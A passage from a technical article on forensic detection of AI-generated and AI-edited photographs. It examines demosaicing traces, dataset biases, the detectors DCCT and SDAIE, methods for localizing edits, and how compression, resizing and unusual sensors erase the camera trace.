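Compression lowered the false alarm rate on real photographs from about 20% to 5% because it made the files more like the photographs in the training set. It could not have lowered the rate by destroying traces of generation, since real photographs contain none.

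Image size also affects the detectors' accuracy. The networks resized every image to 224×224 pixels, which leaves different marks depending on the original size. After equalizing the compression, Grommelt and colleagues found that the detectors did worse on photographs close in size to the generated training images.

DCCT avoids the resizing problem by using small crops at their original scale. But a 64×64-pixel crop covers a smaller part of the scene in a 1,024-pixel image than in a 450-pixel one, so objects look larger in the crop from the 1,024-pixel image. Crops also preserve the marks of JPEG compression. Zhong and colleagues compress only 5% of the crops during training, at a random quality between 70 and 100, so the rest keep any format difference in the collection.

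JPEG might even produce the color correlations that DCCT is supposed to find. The format stores each pixel as a brightness Y and two color values, Cb and Cr. The main conversion formulas are

red = Y + 1.402 · Cr
green = Y − 0.344 · Cb − 0.714 · Cr
blue = Y + 1.772 · Cb

Many JPEG files store only one pair of color values, Cb and Cr, for each block of 2×2 pixels. Suppose two neighboring pixels in a block have brightness values of 100 and 110 and share a Cb of −10 and a Cr of 20. From the first pixel to the second, red rises from 128 to 138, green from 89 to 99, and blue from 82 to 92. All three channels therefore have the same fine detail within the block, as they roughly do after demosaicing. The blocks are also the same size as the Bayer tile. A PNG file from a generator lacks these properties. Such a JPEG file might look much like a freshly demosaiced photograph to a network that predicts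 hidden colors, wherever the file's content came from.

However, format can't be the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues also compressed the test images at qualities from 70 to 100 and shrank them to between 0.6 and 0.9 of their size. DCCT clearly outperformed Chen and colleagues' method at every setting, so its accuracy can't have dropped to chance, as the accuracy of Grommelt's networks almost did. The reconstructed images also suggest that DCCT doesn't detect only file formats, since a format detector should have caught them if Chen and colleagues saved them in the same format as their other generated images. But DCCT's resilience to shrinking also counts against the demosaicing explanation, because resizing disrupts the trace.

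Removing the biases can also raise accuracy. Grommelt and colleagues retrained their networks using photographs about the same size as the generated images, with all images at JPEG quality 96 and equal numbers for each subject. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74%. The researchers had expected a format difference shared by all of GenImage to help detectors transfer from one generator to another. They suggest that accuracy rose because the networks now had to learn actual traces of generation. Bias in a benchmark can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, and DCCT's 97.25% could be off in either direction.

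*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses two better test sets. One is a version of GenImage with 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images, whose JPEG quality is about the same as that of the photographs. The other is Synthbuster, from which Sotelo and colleagues took their generated images, chosen because neither its photographs nor its generated images carry JPEG marks. If DCCT scored high on both sets, format differences could explain little of its performance.

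The real and generated images could still differ in subject and style. Grommelt and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a different collection of web images, so a detector might learn to tell LAION's style from ImageNet's. They recommend training a detector on the same photographs as the generator.

### How much the Bayer mask matters

The best evidence for the camera explanation is an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues replaced the Bayer mask with a random choice of red, green or blue. Average accuracy on GenImage fell from 97.27% to 89.92%. Both versions used the same files, so the drop can't be due to a format difference that any mask would expose equally.

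However, a random mask also makes the prediction task harder for reasons unrelated to cameras. The network can work out which color each position holds when the mask is regular, but not when the mask picks a color at random for each pixel. The flat area with 120 in red, 110 in green and 100 in blue then turns into random speckle, which can hide the real detail after high-pass filtering. Accuracy would probably drop even if none of the photographs had come from a camera with color filters.

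The experiment therefore shows that a regular mask helps, but not that it has to be a Bayer pattern. A fairer comparison would use another regular layout, such as repeating columns of red, green and blue. Even that comparison might not separate camera traces from JPEG traces, because the color blocks of many JPEG files also repeat every two pixels. A direct test would start from full-size camera files in one format and measure DCCT's score before and after shifting the mask by one pixel or shrinking the pictures.

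Much of DCCT's accuracy doesn't depend on the mask, since it still performs about as well as Effort with the random mask. High-pass filtering matters more, as accuracy falls to 84.32% without it. The cutoff has less effect. Reducing it from 7 to 3 leaves accuracy at 97.21%, while raising it to 15 lowers accuracy to 95.18%. The useful information evidently lies in very small differences between pixels, which would be expected to contain demosaicing traces, but also sensor noise, compression marks and decoder errors.

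### Learning from camera metadata

Cameras usually store EXIF metadata in their image files, such as the camera model, aperture and exposure time. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which shares all three of DCCT's authors, trains a network to predict 14 of these entries from the pixels alone. The resulting detector, SDAIE, should learn how a camera's hardware and settings affect a picture, without the assumption that demosaicing matters most. It doesn't read the metadata of the pictures it tests, so removing the metadata doesn't affect its results.

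The training set contained 930,000 photographs. For seven entries, such as the camera model, the network chooses among categories. For the other seven, such as focal length, it compares two photographs and estimates which has the higher value:

P(A ≥ B) = Φ((g(A) − g(B))/√2)

Here g is the network's score for a photograph and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the estimated probability is 76%. The network receives only 64×64-pixel patches, without their positions, after they pass through the same 30 high-pass filters that DCCT uses. This makes it hard for the network to rely on the subject of a picture.

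SDAIE's one-class version summarizes each photograph in 528 numbers and fits a mixture of five Gaussian distributions to 10,000 photographs. It flags an image if the mixture gives it a lower likelihood than it gives 98% of those photographs. Its accuracy averaged 81.02% over 17 generators, with 89.3% on diffusion models and 71.7% on generative adversarial networks. Zhong, Zou and colleagues suggest that some of these networks can partly mimic camera residuals because they learn from narrow sets of photographs, such as faces. If so, this is evidence against the general assumption behind DCCT's proposition.

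The one-class version of DCCT scores 94.48% on BigGAN, while the one-class version of SDAIE scores 57.85%. At their nominal false alarm rates of 5% and 2%, DCCT's version catches about 94% of BigGAN's images and SDAIE's only about 18%. Both tests use ImageNet photographs, but the BigGAN images were 128×128 pixels in DCCT's test and 256×256 in SDAIE's. The detectors may respond to different properties, or the smaller images may stand out for reasons unrelated to cameras.

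A second version of SDAIE also trains on 360,000 images from one older generator, ProGAN, and an equal number of photographs. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's features close to those learned from metadata. This version averaged 94.30% accuracy on the 17 generators and 94.8% on seven further sets of generated images, including FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Midjourney 7. Without the extra term, accuracy on the 17 generators was about 8 percentage points lower, so the metadata training helps.

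DCCT reports higher scores than SDAIE on the four newer generators that both studies tested, such as 99.1% against 96.2% on FLUX.1. The figures aren't directly comparable, though. UnivFD, an older detector that both studies used as a baseline, scored 76.4% on FLUX.1 in the DCCT study and 0.1% in the SDAIE study, and the two teams had trained it on different generators.

JPEG compression at quality 95 reduces SDAIE's accuracy from 94.30% to 78.47%, and halving the width and height of the images reduces it to 79.52%, even though training included compressed, blurred and shrunken images. Without such images in training, accuracy after JPEG compression is 49.97%, no better than chance. This could mean that compression destroys the camera's fine traces, or that the detector partly learned to recognize compression. Both explanations are possible with the standard ProGAN training collection because,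 according to Grommelt and colleagues, most of its photographs were JPEG files before they were resized to 256×256 pixels. Zhong, Zou and colleagues point out that their tests pair different generators with different sources of photographs, and call for one shared set.

The second version also classified 98.7% of 1,000 cartoons, drawn by hand or on a computer, as not AI-generated. Cartoons have no demosaicing trace, sensor noise or lens effects, so a detector that flagged pictures for lacking a camera's traces would have flagged nearly all of them. After training on ProGAN images, SDAIE evidently responds to signs of generation, either in addition to missing camera traces or instead of them.

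## Finding edited regions from local disagreement

If someone replaces a single object in a photograph, most of the pixels are still original, so a score for the whole picture may look normal. The local test uses the original pixels as a reference for how strong the demosaicing trace should be after this camera's processing. The new content may have no trace because an editor resized or blurred it or a generator produced it, or it may have a trace with a different CFA phase.

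### Mapping where the trace is missing

In 2012, Ferrara and colleagues designed a method for finding areas without demosaicing traces. It uses only the green channel and assumes the analyst knows which green pixels the sensor measured.

The method first predicts every green value from its neighbors and keeps the prediction error, as in the one-row model described earlier. The camera's interpolation rule is usually unknown, so the predictor is normally the plain average of the four adjacent pixels.

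Next, it estimates how widely the errors spread around each pixel. At an acquired pixel, it counts only the errors at nearby acquired pixels, and at an interpolated pixel only those at nearby interpolated ones. The local variance is

σ_e²(x, y) = (1/c) · [Σ α_ij · e²(x + i, y + j) − μ_e²]

The weights α_ij add up to 1 and shrink with distance, μ_e is the weighted average of the errors, and c = 1 − Σ α_ij² corrects for the small number of pixels.

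The method then divides the picture into blocks, which can be as small as 2×2 pixels, and calculates one number for each:

L = log(GM_A / GM_I)

GM_A is the geometric mean of the local variances at the block's acquired pixels, and GM_I is the same for its interpolated pixels. In a 2×2 block, which has two of each, variances of 12 and 3 at the acquired pixels and 2 and 0.5 at the interpolated ones give geometric means of 6 and 1, so L is about 1.8 (using natural logarithms). Taking the ratio removes much of the scene's influence. Ten times the contrast would make all four variances 100 times as large but leave L at 1.8. In an area that never went through demosaicing, the two kinds of pixel have similar variances, so L is near 0.

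Single values of L are noisy, and a block with a value of 0.5 could belong to either group. Ferrara and colleagues therefore treat all the values in a picture as a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. Blocks with the trace have a mean μ₁ above 0 and a standard deviation σ₁, and blocks without it have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ₂. Expectation-maximization, which Popescu and Farid used to find interpolated pixels, estimates μ₁, σ₁ and σ₂ from the picture itself. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a block has the trace:

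P(trace | L) = 1 / (1 + N(L; 0, σ₂²) / N(L; μ₁, σ₁²))

N stands for the Gaussian density. If μ₁ is 1.8 and both standard deviations are 0.6, a value of 0.3 is about 20 times as likely in a block without the trace as in one with it, so the probability that the block has the trace is about 5%. These probabilities form a map of the picture in which edited areas should appear dark. A median filter removes isolated dark blocks from the map, because real edits usually cover connected areas.

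In a fully generated picture, L may be near 0 everywhere. The algorithm still fits two distributions, but the resulting map contains no information about edits.

### Results on four cameras

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on 512×512-pixel crops of 400 uncompressed photographs, 100 each from the Canon EOS 450D and the Nikon D50, D90 and D7000. To imitate an edit, they enlarged a central square of each crop, applied a median filter and shrank the square back, which erased its demosaicing trace. The square still showed the same subject, so the method could detect the edit only from fine pixel statistics.

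In the easiest version of the test, they demosaiced the photographs again with a known rule and used the same rule for prediction. For a square of 128×128 pixels and blocks of 8×8, the AUC was 0.985 with bilinear interpolation and at least 0.995 with three other rules. The results were weaker with the cameras' own, unknown rules, and the bilinear predictor did best on average. The method still clearly outperformed a version of Gallagher and Chen's test that used blocks of the same size.

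Performance dropped noticeably below JPEG quality 95, and at quality 85 the method could no longer distinguish blocks with the trace from blocks without it.

The AUC in this test is calculated over blocks rather than whole pictures. A 512×512-pixel photograph has 4,096 blocks of 8×8 pixels, and an edit of 32×32 pixels covers only 16 of them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the map would show about 200 false alarms, more than ten times the number of edited blocks. The median filter removes many false alarms if they are scattered, but they tend to cluster in flat areas, where the prediction error is almost 0 at both kinds of pixel, in overexposed white areas, which have no trace, and along sharp edges, where many cameras switch to a different interpolation rule. A dark patch that coincides with a white wall is therefore weak evidence of an edit, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that a person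 still has to interpret the map.

They also copied a flower to two places in a photograph from the Nikon D90. The method found the copy that was out of phase with its surroundings, because acquired and interpolated pixels had swapped positions there, which made L negative. It missed the copy that was in phase.

### The odds that a pasted patch lines up

The Bayer tile allows four phases. If someone pastes part of one photograph into another at a random position, the phases match one time in four. The odds are the same for a region copied within a photograph, because the phases match only if the shift is an even number of pixels both horizontally and vertically.

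A test that uses only the green channel misses more edited regions because it cannot detect a shift of one pixel both across and down. The green filters occupy one diagonal of the tile, and this shift puts them back on the same diagonal while swapping red and blue.

| Horizontal move | Vertical move | Green | Red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Match | Match |
| Odd | Odd | Match | Mismatch |
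| Odd | Even | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Even | Odd | Mismatch | Mismatch |

A test that uses only green therefore misses a randomly placed patch half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a test that uses all three colors. If an editor pastes two patches independently, the green test misses both in one case out of 4, and the three-color test in one out of 16.

Edits aren't always placed at random. An editor who replaces a blinking face with the same face from the next frame of a burst may put it at the same coordinates, and the phases will match if the camera delivered both frames with the same framing. Someone who knows about the test can also shift a patch a pixel at a time until the phases match. A matching phase is therefore poor evidence that an area is original, but a clear mismatch is hard to explain without an edit.

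### Keeping false alarms rare

To find a mismatch, an analyst has to determine the phase separately in many small windows, which gives many chances for error. Bammey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test that identifies the phase correctly in 95% of 128×128-pixel blocks. A 1,024×768-pixel photograph has 48 such blocks. If errors are independent, the chance that the test gets all 48 right is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%, so it would wrongly flag roughly nine out of ten genuine photographs of this size as forged.

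Their own statistical method, described earlier for whole images, guards against this by counting the comparisons in every window when it calculates the expected number of false alarms. It compares six pairs of phases and may examine green separately from red and blue, which makes up to 12 comparisons per window, or 576 across 48 windows. To keep the expected number of false alarms below 0.001 per photograph, the method can then flag a comparison only if the probability of its result arising by chance is below about 1.7 in a million.

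Each significant comparison rules out one phase. The method flags a window if every phase still possible there has been ruled out for the whole picture. This could miss an edit that covers much of the picture, because the whole-picture test may then fail to rule out the edit's phase. The method therefore also checks whether at least one phase remains possible in every window, as the same phase should throughout a genuine photograph.

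In tests on 19 photographs that the researchers had demosaiced themselves, the method sometimes favored a wrong phase, but the expected number of false alarms in those cases was always at least 1, far above the threshold of 0.001. The calculation assumes that, without demosaicing, the errors at all positions come from the same distribution. The guarantee may not hold for woven fabric or a photographed screen, whose texture can repeat every two pixels.

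In the method that counts intermediate values, Bammey and colleagues instead use overlapping windows and measure how unevenly the intermediate values fall between the two possible diagonals. A 32×32-pixel window has 512 green pixels on each diagonal. If 300 of them are intermediate values on one diagonal and 200 on the other, the difference is 100/512, or about 0.2. This indicates fairly high confidence, since even the clearest detections rarely reach 0.3.

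They then join neighboring windows that show the same wrong phase into one region and give it the score of its strongest window. Weak windows are therefore kept if their region contains a strong one, while a lone weak window falls below the threshold. This makes the map easier to read but, unlike the statistical method, doesn't limit the expected number of false alarms.

### A network that learns pixel position

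Bammey and colleagues also built a convolutional neural network for this task in 2020. Such a network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it has no direct information about where a pixel is. They trained it to tell whether each pixel lies in an odd or even row and an odd or even column. It can do this only if the picture contains a pattern that repeats every two pixels, which in an ordinary photograph is usually the demosaicing trace.

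This training requires no edited pictures or human labels, since each pixel's coordinates give its position. The network can also train on the photograph being examined, which lets it adapt to the camera's interpolation rule. Where someone has pasted a patch out of phase, the network's predictions are consistently wrong. For example, it may label the odd columns as even throughout the patch.

*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* compares this network with other methods on a database called Trace, whose edits a viewer wouldn't recognize. Its creators shrank the 1,000 raw photographs in RAISE-1k by half to remove their original traces, then processed each one twice with different settings. They replaced an area of one version with the same area from the other. Both versions show the same scene, so a detector can't rely on objects that look out of place.

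The study scores each map with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 on average for random guessing. If an edit covers a tenth of a picture, a map that marks 80% of the edited pixels and 5% of the others scores 0.68.

The table gives the average scores for three kinds of edit. Noiseprint and ManTraNet are general-purpose networks. Noiseprint was trained to recognize the processing of different camera models, and ManTraNet was trained on many kinds of manipulation.

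| Method | Only the phase differs | Algorithm differs, phase random | Two or three processing steps differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-learning network | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Intermediate values | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Noiseprint | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ManTraNet | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The position-learning network apparently relies on phase alone and gains nothing from a change of algorithm. When the algorithm differs and the phase is random, the phases still match in a quarter of the pictures. If the network scored 0 on those pictures and 0.68 on the rest, its average would be 0.51, close to the observed 0.50.

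Noiseprint and ManTraNet show the opposite pattern. They miss phase changes because a convolutional network that isn't trained on position gives the same output for a pattern and a shifted copy of it, except at the border of the edit. Their small positive scores in the second column must therefore come from the change of demosaicing algorithm. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* points out that such a change had been considered almost impossible to detect locally, except with the most basic algorithms.

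The last column is closer to what an analyst encounters, since five sixths of these pictures were JPEG-compressed at qualities from 75 to 100. If the position-learning network scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on the uncompressed sixth, those pictures alone would contribute 0.08 to 0.11 of its 0.13 average, so it must have found very little in the compressed ones. ZERO, a tool that looks for mismatches in JPEG's grid of 8×8-pixel blocks, scored 0.64 on the same set.

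The network's scores also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.33 when only the phase differed and 0.43 when the algorithm differed. In an example where the network couldn't detect the trace, it produced scattered false detections instead of a blank map, so an analyst would have to recognize that the map was useless.

Kong, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Inconsistency Modeling for Image Manipulation Localization*, argue that most classical methods need to know the type of color filter array and can't capture the more complex correlations produced by modern AI cameras. They trained a network to find broken pixel correlations in general, and they report that it does better than existing methods on collections of edited images it wasn't trained on. The network was inspired by demosaicing, but it was also trained to find the boundary of an edit, where the disagreement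 is most visible. Its good results therefore don't show that it uses the demosaicing trace, because a visible seam or a change in noise could also help it.

### AI edits that redraw the whole picture

In inpainting, a user marks part of a photograph and describes what an AI editor should put there. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes the usual procedure for latent diffusion models. Each denoising step generates new content inside the marked region and replaces the rest with the original latent, with noise added to match that step. The picture looks the same outside the region, but the decoder regenerates every pixel there too, as it did in the reconstructed photographs that DCCT mostly missed.

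*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* measured the effect on the background (everything outside the marked region). Encoding and decoding alone accounted for 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum. The background contained 43% of the total change in pixel values.

The same study examined another camera trace, the fixed pattern of tiny differences in sensitivity between a sensor's pixels. Ordinary inpainting destroyed the match with this pattern. When the researchers copied the original pixels back into the background, the match returned exactly. They didn't measure the demosaicing trace, but it is just as fine, so inpainting probably destroys it too, and copying the original pixels back must restore it in the background.

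Several popular tools perform this copying themselves. The researchers ran some of them without modification and gave the results to a detector that judges whole pictures:

| Tool and setting | Background pixels | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers library, default | From the decoder | 95.1% |
| Diffusers library, with cropping around the mask | Original | 56.7% |
| Automatic1111, "Only masked" | Original | 57.2% |
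| Photoshop Generative Fill | Original | 58.1% |

The whole-picture detector reacts mainly to the marks the decoder leaves in the background, so it does little better than guessing when the original background is copied into the edited image. It also flagged 91% of real photographs that had only passed through an encoder and decoder, without any generated content. A local test for demosaicing, by contrast, needs the original background to be copied, because it uses that background as its standard for comparison.

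Even then, the type of local test matters. A generated patch typically has no CFA phase, so the statistical method of Bammey and colleagues has no evidence to rule out any phase in those windows and raises no alarm. The odds of one in four apply only to patches from a camera. The method of Ferrara and colleagues is better suited to generated patches because it tests for a missing trace, but it is also the one that raises false alarms in flat and overexposed areas. If the decoder's enlargement steps leave a false pattern that repeats every two pixels, either method might respond to that instead.

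The size of the edited region shouldn't be a problem in a full-size photograph. The median edit in the 2026 study's benchmark covers about 4% of the picture. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that is 480,000 pixels, or 7,500 blocks of 8×8 pixels.

When the decoder has redrawn the whole picture, neither method has a camera trace to compare with. Newer latents preserve more of the picture but don't restore the trace. On the study's scale, the remaining error in the background was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.63 for FLUX.1 Fill, whose latent keeps four times as many numbers at each grid position. Only RePaint, which works on pixels and keeps the original background, had an error of 0. RePaint took about nine minutes for a picture of 256×256 pixels, while latent models took less than 30 seconds at higher resolution, so few people are likely to use it for everyday edits.

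### How well current tools find AI edits

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of the two kinds of edit. It extends the researchers' earlier collection, *TGIF* (2024), to about 272,000 edits of 3,124 photographs, made with Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1. For most of these models, the researchers saved both the decoder's complete output and a version with only the edited region pasted into the original.

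The researchers tested eight existing localization methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that are edited with the share of edited pixels that the method marks. The table shows the three best methods on pasted edits. The averages cover slightly different sets of generators, because Firefly in Photoshop produces only pasted edits and they didn't paste edits from Stable Diffusion XL, which discolors the whole picture.

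| Method | Region pasted into the original | Whole picture redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

CAT-Net looks for differences in JPEG compression, while TruFor and MMFusion combine the visible picture with learned noise patterns. All three fail almost completely when a decoder has redrawn the background, and their remaining scores may have little to do with forensic traces. On redrawn pictures, TruFor scored 0.22 when the edit replaced an object but only 0.08 when it filled a random rectangle, which suggests that it relies partly on which objects look suspicious.

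None of the eight methods tests specifically for demosaicing, and this collection would be poorly suited to such a test because its photographs come from MSCOCO, and most had probably lost the demosaicing trace before they were edited. CAT-Net could still find pasted regions because many downsized web photographs have a consistent JPEG history. For such pictures, compression marks are more useful than the demosaicing trace, as they were in the compressed part of the Trace database. None of these studies measured how well demosaicing methods find AI edits in full-size camera files.

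The F1 scores cover only edited pictures, so they don't show how often a tool marks part of a genuine one. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) tested this on 500 unedited photographs with odd perspectives or misleading overlaps. Each tool marked an average of between 0.37% and 11.99% of the pixels as edited. The study also tested CAT-Net on 1,341 pairs of stylized images made with Qwen-Image-Edit. The overlap between the area it marked and the area actually edited was only about 10% of their combined area.

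When Mareen and colleagues trained TruFor and MMFusion further on redrawn pictures from all the available generators, the two networks' scores rose to 0.78 and 0.74. But when the extra training used only FLUX.1 edits, neither scored above 0.20 on edits from the two Stable Diffusion models. The networks had apparently learned the marks of particular generators. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) does this deliberately, learning generators' fingerprints to locate diffusion-based inpainting.

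If a user pastes a generated object into an untouched photograph and then sharpens the result with an AI enlargement tool, the tool replaces the remaining camera pixels as well. Mareen and colleagues found that AI enlargement after an edit greatly weakens the traces that forensic tools rely on.

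## Genuine photographs that lack the trace

A photograph can lose its demosaicing trace even if nobody edits it. Websites and messaging apps routinely shrink and compress pictures, which can erase the trace. Some cameras never leave an ordinary trace.

### Shrinking

The simplest way to halve a picture's width and height is to average each block of 2×2 pixels. Each block contains two acquired and two interpolated pixels in the green channel, and one acquired and three interpolated pixels in red and blue. Within each channel, all the new pixels therefore contain the same mixture and have the same variance, so the alternation is gone, although every value still comes from the camera. The photographs in the Trace database were prepared using this effect.

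Shrinking by an odd factor removes the trace slightly less well. When software averages blocks of 3×3 pixels, one block has five acquired and four interpolated green pixels, and the next has four acquired and five interpolated. With bilinear interpolation and independent noise of variance σ² in the acquired pixels, the new pixels have variances of 13.25σ²/81 and 12.75σ²/81. The ratio of these variances is 1.04, whereas it was 4 between acquired and interpolated pixels before shrinking. Detecting such a small difference takes many pixels, and the shrunken picture has only a ninth as many as the original.

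Websites rarely shrink pictures by a whole-number factor. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to three social networks, downloaded them and worked out what each network had done to them. The table applies their findings to a 12-megapixel (4,000×3,000) phone photograph.

| Network | Size limit | JPEG quality | New size | Reduction factor |
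|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 720 pixels wide | 61 to 92 | 720×540 | 5.6 |
| X | 1,200 pixels wide | 87 | 1,200×900 | 3.3 |
| Telegram | 800 pixels high | 85 | 1,067×800 | 3.75 |

On X, every ten pixels in a row of this photograph become three. Suppose the software averages the original pixels that each new pixel covers, and that the odd-numbered green pixels in the row are acquired. The first new pixel covers original pixels 1, 2 and 3 and a third of pixel 4, so 60% of it comes from acquired pixels. For the next two, the share is 50% and 40%, and then the sequence repeats. Each new pixel also covers several rows, and the acquired pixels switch columns from one row to the next, which evens out the shares further. Over the whole picture, the shares from acquired pixels range only from 48% to 52%.

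This small variation repeats every three pixels, but Gallagher and Chen's test detects a pattern that repeats every two. The resized photograph also has only 9% as many pixels as the original. Other resizing methods weight the pixels differently and may leave slightly more or less of the pattern, but an analyst who gets the picture from X is unlikely to find the trace.

Dell'Anna and colleagues found one exception, which was that X did not resize or compress images of 768×768 pixels or less. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 fit within that limit and came back unchanged, so X can preserve a generator's fine patterns while destroying those in a larger camera photograph. A small crop from an original camera file could also keep its trace on X.

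### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, the finest of which resembles a chessboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is generally larger for fine patterns because viewers hardly notice them. Compression therefore weakens or removes these high-frequency patterns, as *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) explains.

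Suppose the brightness in a block alternates in a chessboard pattern between 2 levels above the average and 2 below. The finest wave pattern has a strength of about 13. With the example table in the JPEG standard, the step for this wave pattern is 30 at quality 85, so the 13 rounds to 0. The weaker wave patterns that make up the rest of the chessboard also round to 0, and the block becomes flat. At quality 95, the step is 10, so the 13 rounds to 10 and most of the chessboard survives.

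The demosaicing trace is a difference in variance rather than a fixed chessboard, but it depends on the same frequencies as a chessboard would. The variance alternates only where both a wave and its alias remain. A broad wave has a very fine alias, which JPEG tends to remove first. This fits the results of Ferrara and colleagues, whose method could no longer find the trace at JPEG quality 85.

Even mild compression changes the trace. *PhotoHolmes* (2024), a software library of forensic methods, includes two versions of Bammey and colleagues' position-learning network, the second trained on images compressed at quality 95.

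Where a JPEG file shares color values within 2×2 blocks, as described earlier, only the brightness keeps its full detail. JPEG calculates it as

Y = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

Under bilinear interpolation, again with independent noise of equal strength in all three colors, Y has a variance of 0.40σ² where the sensor measured green, 0.18σ² where it measured red and 0.12σ² where it measured blue. The green diagonal remains visible, although the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.6. The reduced color resolution therefore doesn't erase the trace by itself.

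The separate patterns in red and blue disappear, and they were the only sign of a patch moved by an odd number of pixels in both directions. An analyst would have to rely on the small difference between 0.18 and 0.12.

### Uploads and screenshots

*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes four steps that social networks typically apply to a picture. They convert its format, resize it, enhance it with filters that depend on its content, and compress it as a JPEG. This description is based on a 2016 study of Facebook, and networks keep changing their processing. They also don't disclose it, as *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) points out. Most files in that paper's collection of online images had a JPEG quality between roughly 70 and 95.

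A file's current quality setting is a poor guide to its history, because people forward pictures from one app to another. If one platform has removed the trace, a later save at quality 95 can't restore it. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) imitates this forwarding by sending 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images through eight platforms, including WhatsApp, Instagram and WeChat, two to six times each.

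Screenshots can also lose the trace. A phone screen is usually a little over 1,000 pixels wide, so the phone has to shrink a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph to fit. The trace could survive in the visible part if someone zooms in until one image pixel fills exactly one screen pixel and saves the screenshot losslessly, but people seldom do this.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combines five detectors, three of which rely on fine detail, and analyzes the 106 errors they made on 2,000 images. Of these errors, 66 were false alarms. The misclassified files had a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the others. Sharpness and pixel count made no significant difference.

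Whether sharing a genuine photograph online causes a false alarm depends on the kind of evidence a detector uses. Dell'Anna and colleagues tested a network called MISLNet, whose first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbors and passes on the prediction error, much as Popescu and Farid's algorithm does. It wrongly flagged 3% of camera photographs before they were shared, 22% after sharing on X, 45% after Telegram and 57% after Facebook.

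Another detector, NPR, looks for marks that a generator's enlargement steps leave in 2×2 blocks. It flagged almost none of the shared photographs, but its detection rate on Stable Diffusion XL images fell from 100% to 21% after they were shared on Facebook. Processing had removed the evidence in both cases. A test for a missing demosaicing trace would err in the same direction as MISLNet, because it treats missing evidence as a sign that the picture isn't genuine.

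None of these studies measured the demosaicing trace itself before and after an upload, so the error rate of a test for that trace on shared photographs is unknown.

### Sensors without an ordinary Bayer pattern

An untouched camera file can also lack the usual trace. Foveon sensors, which Sigma has used in several cameras, stack three photodiodes at every pixel. Red light penetrates silicon more deeply than blue, so the depth at which light is absorbed indicates its color. The sensor has no mosaic to demosaic, so no pixel is more interpolated than its neighbor. Sigma's later Quattro sensors are a partial exception. Their lower two layers have a quarter of the top layer's resolution, and filling in the missing values could create a new pattern that repeats every two pixels.

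Some cameras with a Bayer filter can avoid demosaicing by moving the sensor. In pixel-shift mode, the camera typically takes four exposures and moves the sensor by one pixel between them, so that each point of the scene falls once on a red filter, once on a blue filter and twice on green filters. For *Examining Joint Demosaicing and Denoising for Single-, Quad-, and Nona-Bayer Patterns* (2025), Tedla, Punnappurath and colleagues used this mode on a Sony camera to photograph 638 views of textured objects, measuring red, green and blue at every pixel.

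Such a picture should have no demosaicing trace as long as nothing moves. If something moves, the camera may use a single exposure for that area and demosaic it normally. A local test would then detect the trace in only part of the picture and could wrongly flag the picture as edited.

Other sensors have a mosaic that repeats at a different distance. Fujifilm's X-Trans array uses a tile of 6×6 pixels, and many phones have sensors that place filters of the same color next to each other in groups. A Quad-Bayer sensor has groups of 2×2 pixels, a Nona-Bayer sensor groups of 3×3 and a hexadeca-Bayer sensor groups of 4×4. If the camera demosaics such a mosaic directly at full resolution, its green pattern repeats as follows:

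| Filter array | Size of the tile | Green pattern repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer | 2×2 | 2 pixels |
| X-Trans | 6×6 | 3 pixels |
| Quad-Bayer | 4×4 | 4 pixels |
| Nona-Bayer | 6×6 | 6 pixels |
| Hexadeca-Bayer | 8×8 | 8 pixels |

Cameras with grouped sensors leave a trace, but a test made for the Bayer pattern can miss it. In a Quad-Bayer image, the share of pixels with measured green values cycles through 100%, 50%, 0% and 50% from one diagonal to the next. Gallagher and Chen's averages would therefore rise and fall every four diagonals, but their score measures only alternation between neighboring diagonals. An analyst who suspects a grouped sensor can instead look for a peak at a quarter of the sampling rate. This is harder for hexadeca-Bayer sensors because their pattern repeats every 8 pixels, which is also the width of JPEG's blocks, so both produce peaks at the same frequencies.

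A grouped sensor may even leave a stronger trace than an ordinary one. *Inheriting Bayer's Legacy* (2023) shows that the Quad-Bayer spectrum contains six color components, compared with three for the Bayer pattern, which makes aliasing more likely. An analyst detects the aliases that demosaicing fails to remove.

Phones often convert the grouped mosaic into a Bayer mosaic before demosaicing. Baek, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *LatentBurst* that in low light, phones average each group into one large pixel. A 200-megapixel hexadeca-Bayer sensor then outputs a 12.5-megapixel Bayer mosaic, and normal demosaicing leaves the usual trace.

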